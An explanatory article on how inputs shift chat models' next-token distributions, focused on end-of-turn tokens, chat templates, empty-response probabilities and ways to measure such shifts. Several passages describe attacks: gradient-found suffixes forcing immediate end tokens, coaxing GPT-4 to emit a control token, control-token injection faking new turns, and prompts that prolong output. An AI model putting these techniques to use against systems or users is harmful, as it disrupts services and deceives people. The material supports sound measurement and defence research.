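# How adversarial inputs shift next-token distributions in chat-tuned language models

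## How does a chat model end its turn?

A chat-tuned language model writes its reply one token, or small unit of text, at a time. Its vocabulary includes special tokens that mean "the reply is over", and it ends its turn by predicting one of these, just as it predicts a word. An adversarial input is text chosen to change a model's predictions. Most research on such inputs concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to write what its makers trained it to refuse. A smaller body of work studies inputs that make a model stop too early or keep it from stopping.

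Harmless text can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the sum of two numbers, Claude calls a calculator, and the developer's program sends back the result. Anthropic recommends sending the result alone, and Claude then answers the user. If the program adds the words "Here's the result" after the number, Claude sometimes returns an empty response, two or three tokens long and without content, and the interface reports that the turn ended normally. Anthropic attributes this to the conversation showing user text after every tool result, a pattern that Claude follows by ending its turn. The guide gives no rate or controlled comparison, so this explanation is Anthropic's account of its own product rather than an experimental finding.

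### Tokens, logits and the generation loop

A tokenizer prepares text for the model by splitting it into tokens. Common words have their own token, and longer words are split into pieces. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". An English token typically covers three to four characters. According to the documentation, the vocabulary has 151,646 entries, of which 151,643 come from splitting text. The other three are control tokens, which mark structure, such as the end of a document or of a speaker's turn. The network processes them like any other token in the vocabulary.

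At each step the model takes in the whole sequence so far and produces one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. They sum to one, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the distribution unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

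Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and after some question their logits are 5 for "The", 3 for "Paris" and 0 for the end token. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Now suppose a change in the prompt raises the end token's logit to 8 without changing the others. The end token's probability rises to about 94.6%, while "The" falls to 4.7% and "Paris" to 0.6%. The ratio between the two words' probabilities is unchanged, but the model will now most likely end its turn without producing either word.

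*Silent Guardian* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that turns these distributions into a reply. The program running the model picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this until it picks an end token. It can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, or randomly, drawing each token with its own probability. In the first version of the example above, greedy picking never yields an empty reply, but random picking does about once in 170 tries.

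The loop also fixes the probability of a complete response. For a prompt P and a response of n tokens it is a product with one factor per step:

p(response | P) = p(r_1 | P) × p(r_2 | P, r_1) × … × p(end | P, r_1, …, r_n)

The probability of a finished response is a product of next-token probabilities, and the last factor is the probability of the end token. The empty response has no other factor, so its probability equals the probability of the end token at the first step. The stopping probability at each step is the probability of the end token, given that the response has not yet ended.

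### The chat template

The first step comes at a definite place in the sequence. Before a chat model reads a conversation, software puts the messages into a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens and text that shows who is speaking and where each message ends. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation of the company's Llama models, includes a one-question conversation for Llama 3, released in 2024. The model receives these pieces in order:

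1. a token that opens the whole text
2. a header, made of the word "user" between two header tokens
3. the question "What is France's capital?"
4. an end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message
5. a second header, with the word "assistant"
6. **an open position, where the model predicts the first token of its response**

In Meta's longer version of the example, the model starts a sentence about Paris at the open position. When the sentence is complete, the model emits an end-of-turn token, the same kind as the one in fourth place. If it emits that token at the open position instead, the user gets an empty reply.

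Measuring the end token therefore depends on using the correct template. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* tells developers to reproduce the format exactly, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrongly formatted prompt can cause cascading problems in generation. An experimenter who leaves out the assistant header is no longer measuring how the model begins its answer. The same is true when testing a base model, which has been trained on general text but not on chat. It receives plain text without turns and continues it.

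Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generate more structure after the open position. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, begin their output with a control token that introduces a channel. In OpenAI's example for the question "What is 2 + 2?", the output is a short message in an analysis channel, a token that closes this message, and then the answer in a channel named "final". The first token such a model predicts is therefore not the first token of the visible answer, and a reply that looks empty to the user may follow a page of hidden reasoning.

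### How training teaches the end token

A base model learns to predict where a document ends. Qwen's developers, for example, pack many documents into one training sequence and insert an end-of-document token after each. Models learn to end a turn later, during fine-tuning on example conversations. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which covers the company's open-weight Gemma models, states that one formatter marks up all instruction-tuning examples and that the same markup applies when the model is in use, so an end-of-turn token follows each example answer.

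Whether the model learns to produce that token depends on the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an example answer with tokens y_1 to y_n, followed by the end token as y_(n+1), the usual loss is

loss = − Σ m_t · log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over all n + 1 positions and m_t is 1 if position t counts and 0 if the trainer masks it out. Trainers commonly mask the user's words, since the model has no need to imitate them. If the last position counts, each training step raises the end token's logit at the point where the answer is complete. At every earlier position some other token is the correct one, so the same step lowers the end token's logit there, in proportion to the probability it currently has. The model learns in this way both when to stop and when to go on. If a trainer masks the last position by mistake, only the downward pushes remain,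 and one would expect a model that runs on.

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss explicitly says that training examples may end with the token that stops generation. Google's description leaves open whether the end token counts in the loss, because a token can appear in the training text without counting. Some fine-tuning code also introduces a small formatting error by adding its own end token after the one the template supplies. Qwen notes that a doubled end-of-turn token on the last turn does comparatively little harm.

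### Which tokens stop generation

The software that runs the model ends generation, not the network itself. It compares each new token with a stop list and stops when it finds a match. In vLLM, a widely used open-source library for running language models, the *sampling params* let a developer choose which token numbers or text strings stop generation. They also set a minimum and a maximum length, and the default maximum is 16 tokens. Another setting makes the software ignore the end-of-sequence token and keep generating. The same model with the same probabilities can therefore stop in one installation and continue in another.

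The tokens on the list differ between model families, according to the makers' documentation. The table omits the angle brackets and bars that surround the token names in the actual vocabularies. Its last Gemma row is based on Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

| Family | Tokens that end the model's turn or output | Other control tokens and markers | Maker's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | the end-of-sequence token, a closing tag with the letter s | start-of-sequence token; paired markers around user instructions and around the system message | Meta |
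| Llama 3 and 3.1 | `eot_id` (end of turn); from 3.1 also `eom_id` (end of a message that awaits a tool result) | `begin_of_text`; two header tokens around the speaker's role; `end_of_text`, which in 3.1 only base models emit | Meta |
| Qwen | `im_end` | `im_start` at the start of a turn; `endoftext` between documents | Qwen |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | `end_of_turn` | `start_of_turn` | Google |
| Gemma 4 | a closing `turn` token | an opening `turn` token; tokens for thinking and for tool use | Google |
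| gpt-oss | `return` (answer finished); `call` (tool call) | `start`, `channel`, `message`, `constrain`; `end`, which closes a message without stopping generation | OpenAI |

The end-of-turn token's name can change even within a model family. According to Meta's documentation, the name is shorter in Llama 4 than in Llama 3. Gemma 4 also uses different turn markers from earlier Gemma models. An experimenter who reuses a token name from an older version may be tracking the wrong probability.

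Terminology also causes trouble, because most serving software has only one kind of ending, called EOS ("end of sequence"). Qwen's training uses no such token, so its developers assign the EOS role to the end-of-turn token to make ordinary software stop in the right place. gpt-oss has two stopping tokens, and vLLM's *harmony utils* contain a dedicated function that lists them.

In one documented case, a few words of input determine which of two end tokens Llama 3.1 produces. If the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the top of the conversation) contains a line that turns on a code interpreter, the model ends a custom tool call with the token that marks a pause for the tool's result. Otherwise, it ends the call with the end-of-turn token. Meta trained the model to respond to the line this way, and an adversarial input exploits the same dependence of the end token on earlier text.

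A reply can be empty even if the model's first token was not an end token. A user's report on gpt-oss-120b, *Empty response from chat call with small max_token set*, describes replies with no visible content when the maximum length was below 1,000 tokens, although the model had used all the tokens it was allowed. Anthropic's interface returns the reason each response ended, which distinguishes a natural end from a length limit, a refusal by a safety classifier and several other cases.

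### Reading a control token and emitting one

The stop list applies only to tokens that the model emits. In the Llama 3 example, the prompt already contains an end-of-turn token after the user's question, and the model still answers. That token marks the end of the user's message. Control tokens in the input can still mislead a model, for instance by making a user's words look like the start of a new turn, so software usually keeps users from inserting them. By default, tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, raises an error if a text contains the written form of a control token. According to a comment in the copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork, such tokens can "trick a model". A tokenizer in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, instead splits the written form into ordinary text tokens, which have no special function.

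The difference between reading and emitting a token caused a bug in GPT-4 in 2023. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, reported that he had been using GPT-4 to help with code for the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model, when the reply suddenly turned to obesity. GPT-4 had emitted an end-of-document token and then continued with unrelated text, as if a new document had begun. The system ignored the token in the user's message, so Carlini had to get the model to write it by asking it to remove the spaces from a spaced-out version. He told OpenAI on 18 July 2023, and the company replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting the bug.

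Carlini guessed that the base model had learned an end-of-document token in its general training, and that chat training had added a different token for the end of the conversation. If the serving software stopped only at the conversation token, a model that emitted the document token would keep generating and start a new document. OpenAI did not publish the cause. Qwen's documentation describes two such tokens with separate roles, which makes Carlini's guess plausible but doesn't confirm it for GPT-4.

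### White-box and black-box access

Software commonly blocks control tokens in user text, so the relevant inputs consist mostly of ordinary tokens that indirectly change the probability of an end token. How someone can find these inputs depends on their access to the model. Someone with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can read every logit and compute gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would affect the end token's probability. Open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss allow this. Someone with black-box access, such as a user of Claude or GPT-4, sees only the model's outputs.

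Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, note that gradient-based attacks need white-box access, but that earlier researchers had seen some of them transfer, meaning they worked on black-box models they had not been optimised for. Zhao and colleagues likewise consider two situations. In the first, the person altering a text has the target model's parameters. In the second, that person knows only the range of models that might read the text, so success depends on transfer.

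An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens chosen to change a model's output when added after a prompt, often found with a gradient-guided search such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Geiping and colleagues report using GCG to find 16-token strings that made LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, emit its end token immediately, whatever instruction came before.

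## How likely is a model to end its turn at once on an ordinary prompt?

Judging how such a string affects a model requires knowing how likely the same model is to return nothing on an ordinary prompt. Researchers measured this probability for three models from 2023 and found values between about two in a million and one in ten thousand. Even so, for one of the three, the empty response was the most probable single response to most prompts.

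### The most probable response

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, gave the same 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. The instructions, each under 256 tokens, came from databricks-dolly-15k, a public set of requests with reference answers. Alpaca and Guanaco each received them in the format used for their own fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B has no such format, so the researchers used Alpaca's.

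For each prompt they measured the probability of an empty response and determined the mode, meaning the most probable of all possible responses.

| Model | Probability of an empty response (geometric mean) | Prompts whose mode is the empty response | Length at which an answer with 0.8 per token becomes less probable than silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 9,000 | 70.7% | 41 tokens |
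| Alpaca | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 56,000 | 16.0% | 49 tokens |
| Guanaco | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 400,000 | 7.7% | 58 tokens |

Alpaca typically ends its turn at once about one time in 56,000 (second column), yet for 16% of prompts no single response is more probable than the empty one (third column). Both can be true because a complete answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If Alpaca gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The empty response has only one factor, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it is almost 90,000 times as probable as that answer. All non-empty answers together still have a probability of 99.998%, but it is spread over an enormous number of wordings.

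The last column applies the same arithmetic to all three models. Guanaco's probability of an empty response is about 45 times lower than LLaMA-7B's, but adding 17 tokens with probability 0.8 each lowers an answer's probability by about the same factor. Making an empty response much less likely therefore does little to stop it from being the single most likely response when answers are long.

A long answer can still be the mode if the model gives every token a probability close to 1. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, gives the example of a request to recite the Declaration of Independence, for which Alpaca's mode is the first 151 tokens of the preamble. To be more probable than a typical empty response, those tokens need an average probability above 0.93, which is plausible for a memorized text. For a request for a brief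 paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, the mode is empty. Many good answers are shorter than 151 tokens, but nothing in the request makes one wording much more probable than the rest.

Yoshida tested this pattern by sampling five responses per prompt and using their probabilities to estimate how widely the model spreads probability over different answers. For Alpaca and Guanaco, empty modes occurred mostly where the spread was wide. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, they also occurred where it was narrow. An immediate end token isn't necessarily a mistake for a base model, because a web page can end at any point.

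The probabilities in the table are geometric means, which are calculated by averaging logarithms. They describe a typical prompt and can understate how often empty responses occur across a set of prompts. If one prompt has a 1% chance of an empty response and another has a chance of one in a million, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, but a user who alternates between them will get an empty response about once in 200 tries.

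### How exact search finds the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can list all possible responses. Their search method, which Yoshida and colleagues adopted, finds the mode (the most likely response) without listing them all.

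The search keeps a record of the most probable complete response found so far. It tries the end token first, so the first entry is the empty response. It then builds other answers one token at a time. Each token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so an answer can only become less probable as it grows. Once a partial answer is less probable than the recorded response, all its continuations will be too, so the search drops that branch. Whenever the search completes a more probable answer, that answer replaces the recorded one. When no branches remain, the recorded response is the mode.

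When the empty response is relatively probable, the search runs faster because it can drop other branches early. Some branches in the LLaMA models still ran to hundreds of tokens, and Yoshida and colleagues had to develop a memory-saving method to run the search on a single GPU.

### Why users rarely get an empty reply

Chat software generates a response token by token and does not search for the mode, the single most probable complete response. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. At the first step, the end token has a probability of only 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, far below that of the most probable opening word, so it isn't chosen. The low probability of the complete answer doesn't affect this choice.

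Stahlberg and Byrne showed the difference on a translation model and 2,169 English sentences. Exact search found that the mode, the model's most probable German translation, was empty for 51.8% of them. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search with ten candidates returned any empty translations. Beam search extends several promising partial translations in parallel, so it comes closer to finding the mode than greedy decoding does.

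Random sampling returns an empty response to a typical Alpaca prompt once in 56,000 tries. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling, so an end token this unlikely can't be drawn at all. For comparison with an ordinary word, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports how likely Olmo-3-7B, a recent base model, was to begin its response to mathematical problems with "Okay". Directly after the prompt, the word had a mean probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and an average rank of 542nd. None of 2,000 sampled responses to a separate set of problems began with it.

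The same experiment shows how quickly such a token can become likely. After a paragraph break, "Okay" ranked first on every problem, with a mean probability of 0.56, roughly 43,000 times its earlier value. An input would have to multiply the odds of Alpaca's end token by about 56,000 to make ending the turn at once as likely as answering. "Okay" is not an end token, and no one chose the word or the break to attack the model. Still, the result makes it less surprising that a small change in context could cause a shift of that size.

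### Noise in the data or error in the model

Researchers disagree about why the empty response has enough probability to become the mode. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have an empty mode if its training data contains a little noise. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally likely, and a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of M bad outputs instead, also equally likely. A perfect model then gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. A bad output becomes the mode when

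ε > 1 / (1 + N/M).

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad outputs, noise has to make up more than a third of the data before a bad output is more likely than any single good one. If the abstract of a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions and there are still 10 bad outputs, the threshold drops to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would then be more than enough, although sampling would return a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

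The empty response is a single bad output, so M is 1. At the probability Alpaca typically gives it, the empty response is more likely than any single good answer once there are more than about 56,000 equally likely good answers. Sixteen independent choices between two wordings produce 65,536.

Real training data contains such noise. According to Yoshida, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English pairs in Europarl, a collection of texts from the European Parliament, have an empty English text. Alpaca provides more direct evidence, because 28 of its 52,000 training examples (about 0.05%) have a tag that stands in for a missing output. This noise made the tag the most probable response to 46 of the 1,000 test prompts (4.6%).

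Stahlberg and Byrne had interpreted their translation result as a model error, a failure to learn that a translation must convey the content of the original. A larger and better model still had an empty output as the most probable translation for 25.8% of sentences, down from 51.8%. Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because the search then favoured translations just above the minimum length. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model had a general bias towards short outputs.

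Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data. When they decoded 200 test sentences with a beam of 512 candidates, about half of the translations were still empty, so empty training examples can't explain the result.

They found two other causes. The first is label smoothing, a training method that discourages complete confidence. In their models, the correct token had a target probability of 0.9, and all the other tokens shared the remaining 0.1. This lowers the probability of every token in a good translation, and the losses add up. For a 20-token translation from German to English, the natural logarithm of the probability fell from about −8.0 without smoothing to −10.2 with it. For the empty translation, it fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, so smoothing made the empty translation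 the more probable of the two. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) likewise found that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty translation is more probable than the one from beam search. Methods that give many tokens a probability of exactly zero reduced how often this happened.

Smoothing was only part of the cause, because 43% of German-English translations were still empty without it. The second cause is that the same end token closes sentences of every length. Training makes this token likely overall, and some of that probability carries over to positions where it never occurred in training, including the first. When Shi and colleagues used separate end tokens for different lengths, the German-English model's probability of stopping at the first step fell from about 8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5%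 to 2.5%.

Yoshida replies that removing empty examples from the training data still leaves truncated ones. In one Europarl pair, a German sentence about song lyrics is translated only as "And". A model trained on translations that break off at odd places may reasonably assign some probability to one that ends before the first word. Yoshida accepts that this prediction is still an error when the data contains no empty translations, but attributes it to a wrong generalisation from noise.

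Yoshida and colleagues also report a case where they blame the model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to add a fifth sentence to four-sentence stories. The stories were much cleaner than translation data, yet the model gave the empty continuation an average probability of four or five in 10,000, and the empty continuation was the single most likely one for 28.7% of the 1,571 stories. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning did not completely overwrite what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where documents end.

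The same explanation fits Alpaca and Guanaco well. Their fine-tuning taught them to give full responses, so ending immediately is an error for them but not for LLaMA-7B. On identical prompts, Alpaca's probability of an empty response was about one-sixth of LLaMA-7B's, as expected if fine-tuning reduces an inherited tendency to end at once without removing it. The second cause that Shi and colleagues identified may also contribute, because chat models use one end token for answers of every length, but they tested only translation models.

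Wherever the remaining probability comes from, the noise argument explains why so little of it is enough to make the empty output the mode, and why the rest of the distribution can still be sensible. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, one model's mode was the empty translation, with a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The best 12-token translation, a correct English sentence, had a probability of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁵.

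### Current chat models

Searches found no 2025 or 2026 measurement of this probability on a current chat model. The figures for LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco are three years old, and newer models may differ considerably. Several recent studies measure the first token of a response, which at least narrows the range of plausible values.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gives its most probable first token a mean probability of 0.995. That token is presumably an ordinary opening, in which case all other tokens, including any end token, share the remaining 0.5%. The 20th most probable token has a mean probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, well below Guanaco's figure for the end token. Gemma's end token is even less probable if it usually ranks below 20th, but these figures don't show its rank.

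An empty mode is also less likely when a model concentrates its probability on a few wordings like this, because each of them becomes more probable. Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times in July 2023, and 18 of the responses began with "Upon". A model whose responses vary so little may well have a sonnet as its mode, despite the enormous number of possible sonnets.

This probability is hard to obtain for closed models. The interfaces of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens when *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) used them to study how responses begin. An end token as improbable as Guanaco's would almost certainly be missing from such a list. At that probability, it would take about 1.2 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one empty reply.

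With reasoning models, an experimenter also has to decide which step counts as the first. *Do Stop Me Now* placed an empty reasoning phase in the model's turn and then measured the first token of the visible answer. The same method would work for the end token, although a model that has skipped its reasoning is in an unusual situation and may behave differently from one that has reasoned at length.

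Incomplete training can make empty responses common without any attack. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to follow the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions and to close its answer with a special token. Some under-trained versions produced that token among their first few tokens, which left the response empty. The paper therefore reports the share of non-empty responses separately from the accuracy within them, to distinguish models that returned nothing from models that followed the wrong instruction.

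### How the stopping probability changes within a response

The stopping probability must rise steeply near the end of an answer. If it stayed at its first-step value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, the average response would be about 56,000 tokens long.

Shi, Knight and Deniz Yuret had observed such a rise in a translation network in 2016. They reported that one unit in the network counted the words of the original, then counted down as the translation grew. The probability of the end token jumped at about the time the counter returned to zero.

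Unlike a translation, an answer in a chat usually has no natural length, so the model has to rely on other signs that the answer is complete. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured one such sign in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images as well as text, to prepare an attack that prolongs output. The model described 10,000 ordinary images, half from each of two public collections. For every token in the descriptions, the researchers recorded the probability that the end token would come next. They then labelled the tokens by part of speech with standard software and averaged the probabilities for each label.

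The stopping probability was much higher after punctuation than after other tokens. It was low after "-ing" verbs and after adjectives and adverbs, which other words usually follow. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in three other image-reading models, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, although the values differed. Many of the averages were so small that the researchers multiplied them by 100,000 before using them.

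Part of this result arises because nearly all descriptions end with a full stop, which puts the positions where the model is finished in the punctuation group. That group also contains commas and earlier full stops, where the model has more to add. Its average therefore mixes a few high values with many low ones and is a poor guide to the value at any single full stop. The measurement also doesn't show that punctuation causes the rise. Completing a description may make both a full stop and the end of the turn more likely. Separating these explanations would require inserting a full stop into an unfinished sentence and measuring how much the stopping probability rises.

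The descriptions were also short, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B writing about 67 tokens per image on one of the image collections. A long argument or a computer program may follow a different pattern.

### More than one end token

Many models can emit an end-of-document token as well as an end-of-turn token. I found no measurement of how current chat models divide their probability between the two. If the stop list contains both tokens, the probability of stopping is the sum of their probabilities, so an experimenter who records only one underestimates it.

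If the list of stop tokens contains only one of the two end tokens, the response continues when the model samples the other. Suppose that at the end of an answer a model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.90 and the end-of-document token 0.05, and only the first is on the list. With random sampling, one response in 20 then runs past where it should have stopped. Carlini suspected this kind of mismatch in GPT-4.

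Guanaco posed a related problem in the exact search. It was trained on multi-turn conversations and tended to continue with further messages instead of producing an end token after its own. Yoshida and colleagues therefore treated the text that opens a new message as a second end marker, so they partly decided what counted as the end of Guanaco's response.

Other control tokens can also appear in the wrong place. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes such errors in a model that uses the gpt-oss message format and works through a task over many requests. The researchers report that misplaced channel and call tokens became more common when they sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which draws each token with the model's own probability instead of favouring the likeliest ones. Even a very small probability adds up over a long task. If the chance of the mistake is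 one in 100,000 per token, a model that writes 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance of making it at least once.

A misplaced control token can affect every later step. With each new request, the program sends the whole conversation back as text, and the server converts it into tokens again. The control token returns as several ordinary text tokens that spell out its name, so the model reads a malformed message each time. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, an interface that sent back the original token numbers would avoid this.

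## How is a shift in the next-token distribution measured?

To measure the effect of added tokens, researchers compute the next-token distribution twice at the same position, once with the tokens and once without. For silencing, that position is the first step of the response. Each distribution covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers usually reduce the difference to a single number. They can do this in several ways, and a suffix that looks powerful by one measure can look weak by another.

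### Probability and rank

The end token's probability has the most direct meaning, because at the first step it is the share of randomly sampled responses that will be empty. It is less useful for tracking changes between small values. For example, an increase from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, Alpaca's typical value, to 0.001 is a 56-fold change but less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The end token's rank is its place in a list of all tokens from most to least probable. Greedy decoding ends the response exactly when an end token ranks first, but rank doesn't measure how far apart the tokens' probabilities are. A second-ranked token may have a probability of 49% or 0.4%. A token can also rank first with a low probability. If the end token has a probability of 3% at the start of a response and no other token has more than 2%, greedy decoding always returns an empty response, while random sampling does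 so 3% of the time.

Rank and probability can move in opposite directions. Yoshida and colleagues found this for complete outputs in a Chinese-English translation model. As the Chinese sentences grew longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the empty translation ranked first more often because the probability of any single full translation fell faster.

### Logit differences and log-odds

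A raw logit is harder to interpret because token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two models can have end-token logits of 12 and 20 and still be equally likely to stop.

Subtracting one token's logit from another's removes this problem. Dividing the softmax formula for token a by the formula for token b cancels the shared denominator, which leaves

z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b).

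This logit difference is useful for comparing the end token with one other token, such as the word that would otherwise open the answer, but it ignores the rest. Take the earlier example in which "The" has a logit of 5, "Paris" 3 and the end token 0. Suppose a suffix lowers "The" to 0 and raises "Paris" to 5. The difference between the end token and "The" rises from −5 to 0, but the end token's probability rises only from 0.59% to 0.66%, because "Paris" now has the logit of 5 that "The" had before.

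Log-odds compare the end token with all other tokens together:

log(p_end / (1 − p_end)) = z_end − log(sum of exp(z_j) over all other tokens j)

If a suffix raises the end token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the token's log-odds rise by exactly the same amount. Log-odds also still show shifts when the probability is near 0 or 1 and hardly changes. The table tracks an end token that starts at Alpaca's typical value.

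| End token's probability | Log-odds | Change in log-odds from the start | Expected empty responses in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | −10.9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.9 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 13.9 | 950 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 15.5 | 990 |

The starting log-odds are log(1.8 × 10⁻⁵), or −10.9, since 1 − p is almost exactly 1. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so reaching it takes a rise of 10.9 units. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, so reaching it takes 13.9. More than half of the rise from −10.9 to 0 happens while the probability of silence is still below 1%. A suffix can therefore shift the distribution a long way before anyone who reads only sampled replies would notice.

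Probabilities and log-odds have the same meaning in every model, whatever the overall level of its logits or the size of its vocabulary. Comparing them across models requires the same sampling temperature, because software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.6, a logit difference of 5 becomes 8.3.

The same change in log-odds can produce very different final probabilities in different models, because their starting probabilities differ. An increase of 11 units would raise the typical probability of an empty response to about 52% in Alpaca, 13% in Guanaco and 87% in LLaMA-7B. Comparing models therefore requires both the change in log-odds and the final probability.

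### KL divergence

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions as a whole. If P is the distribution with the added tokens and Q the one without them, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P_i · log(P_i / Q_i),

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can detect changes in tokens that the experimenter hadn't thought to track.

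KL divergence doesn't show which tokens changed. In the three-token example, suppose "The" and "Paris" swap logits and the end token's logit stays the same. The KL divergence is 1.51, although the model is no more likely to stop. Now suppose the probability of an end token rises from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.01 and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion. The model is now more than 500 times as likely to stop, but the KL divergence is only 0.05.

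An experimenter can separate the two kinds of change. If p is the end token's probability without the added tokens and p′ its probability with them, then

D(P‖Q) = p′ · log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) + (1 − p′) · D_rest.

D_rest is the KL divergence among the remaining tokens, after rescaling their probabilities in each distribution to sum to one. The terms before it depend only on the probabilities of stopping and continuing, so they are zero when the two words swap places. If the end token's logit rises from 0 to 8 instead, D_rest is zero and the other terms sum to the full divergence of 4.65. A large D_rest means the suffix changed what the model would write if it continued.

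KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. For the rise from 0 to 8, D(P‖Q) is 4.65 but D(Q‖P) is 2.87. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which distribution came first.

### From the stopping probability to the length of a response

Truncation and over-long generation unfold over many steps, so one distribution isn't enough to describe them. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, a paper on prompts that prolong a model's output, write h_t for the stopping probability at step t. Let τ be the step at which the end token appears, so that an empty response has τ = 1. The probability that a response is still unfinished after t steps is

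P(τ > t) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t).

The stopping probability depends on the words the model has already produced, so for a set of sampled responses, h_t has to be the average over only those still running at step t.

The expected length follows from a way of counting. A response that ends at step 3 is unfinished after 0, 1 and 2 steps, which makes three occasions. In general, a response of length τ is unfinished on exactly τ occasions, so the average length is the sum of the probabilities of being unfinished:

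E[τ] = P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) + …
= 1 + (1 − h_1) + (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) + …

This length includes the end token. If the software cuts responses off after B tokens, the sum has only its first B terms. If the stopping probability is a constant h, the sum equals 1/h without a cutoff and (1 − (1 − h)^B)/h with a cutoff at B tokens.

A length limit can hide much of an adversarial input's effect on response length. Suppose the input lowers the probability of stopping at each token from a constant 0.01 to a constant 0.001. Without a limit, the mean length rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 tokens. With a limit of 500 tokens, it rises only from about 99 to 394, and 61% of the responses to the adversarial input are cut off before they finish.

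Miao and colleagues use the same sum to derive a minimum expected length. Suppose a prompt makes the model open its response with a chosen phrase of M tokens with probability π, and the stopping probability never exceeds q afterwards. Then the expected length is at least

π × [M + (1 − (1 − q)^(B − M))/q].

For a 10-token phrase with π = 0.5, q = 0.001 and a limit of 1,010 tokens, this comes to about 321 tokens. The condition on q is demanding because it has to hold for every response the model might be writing, including those in which the answer is already complete and the stopping probability would normally be high.

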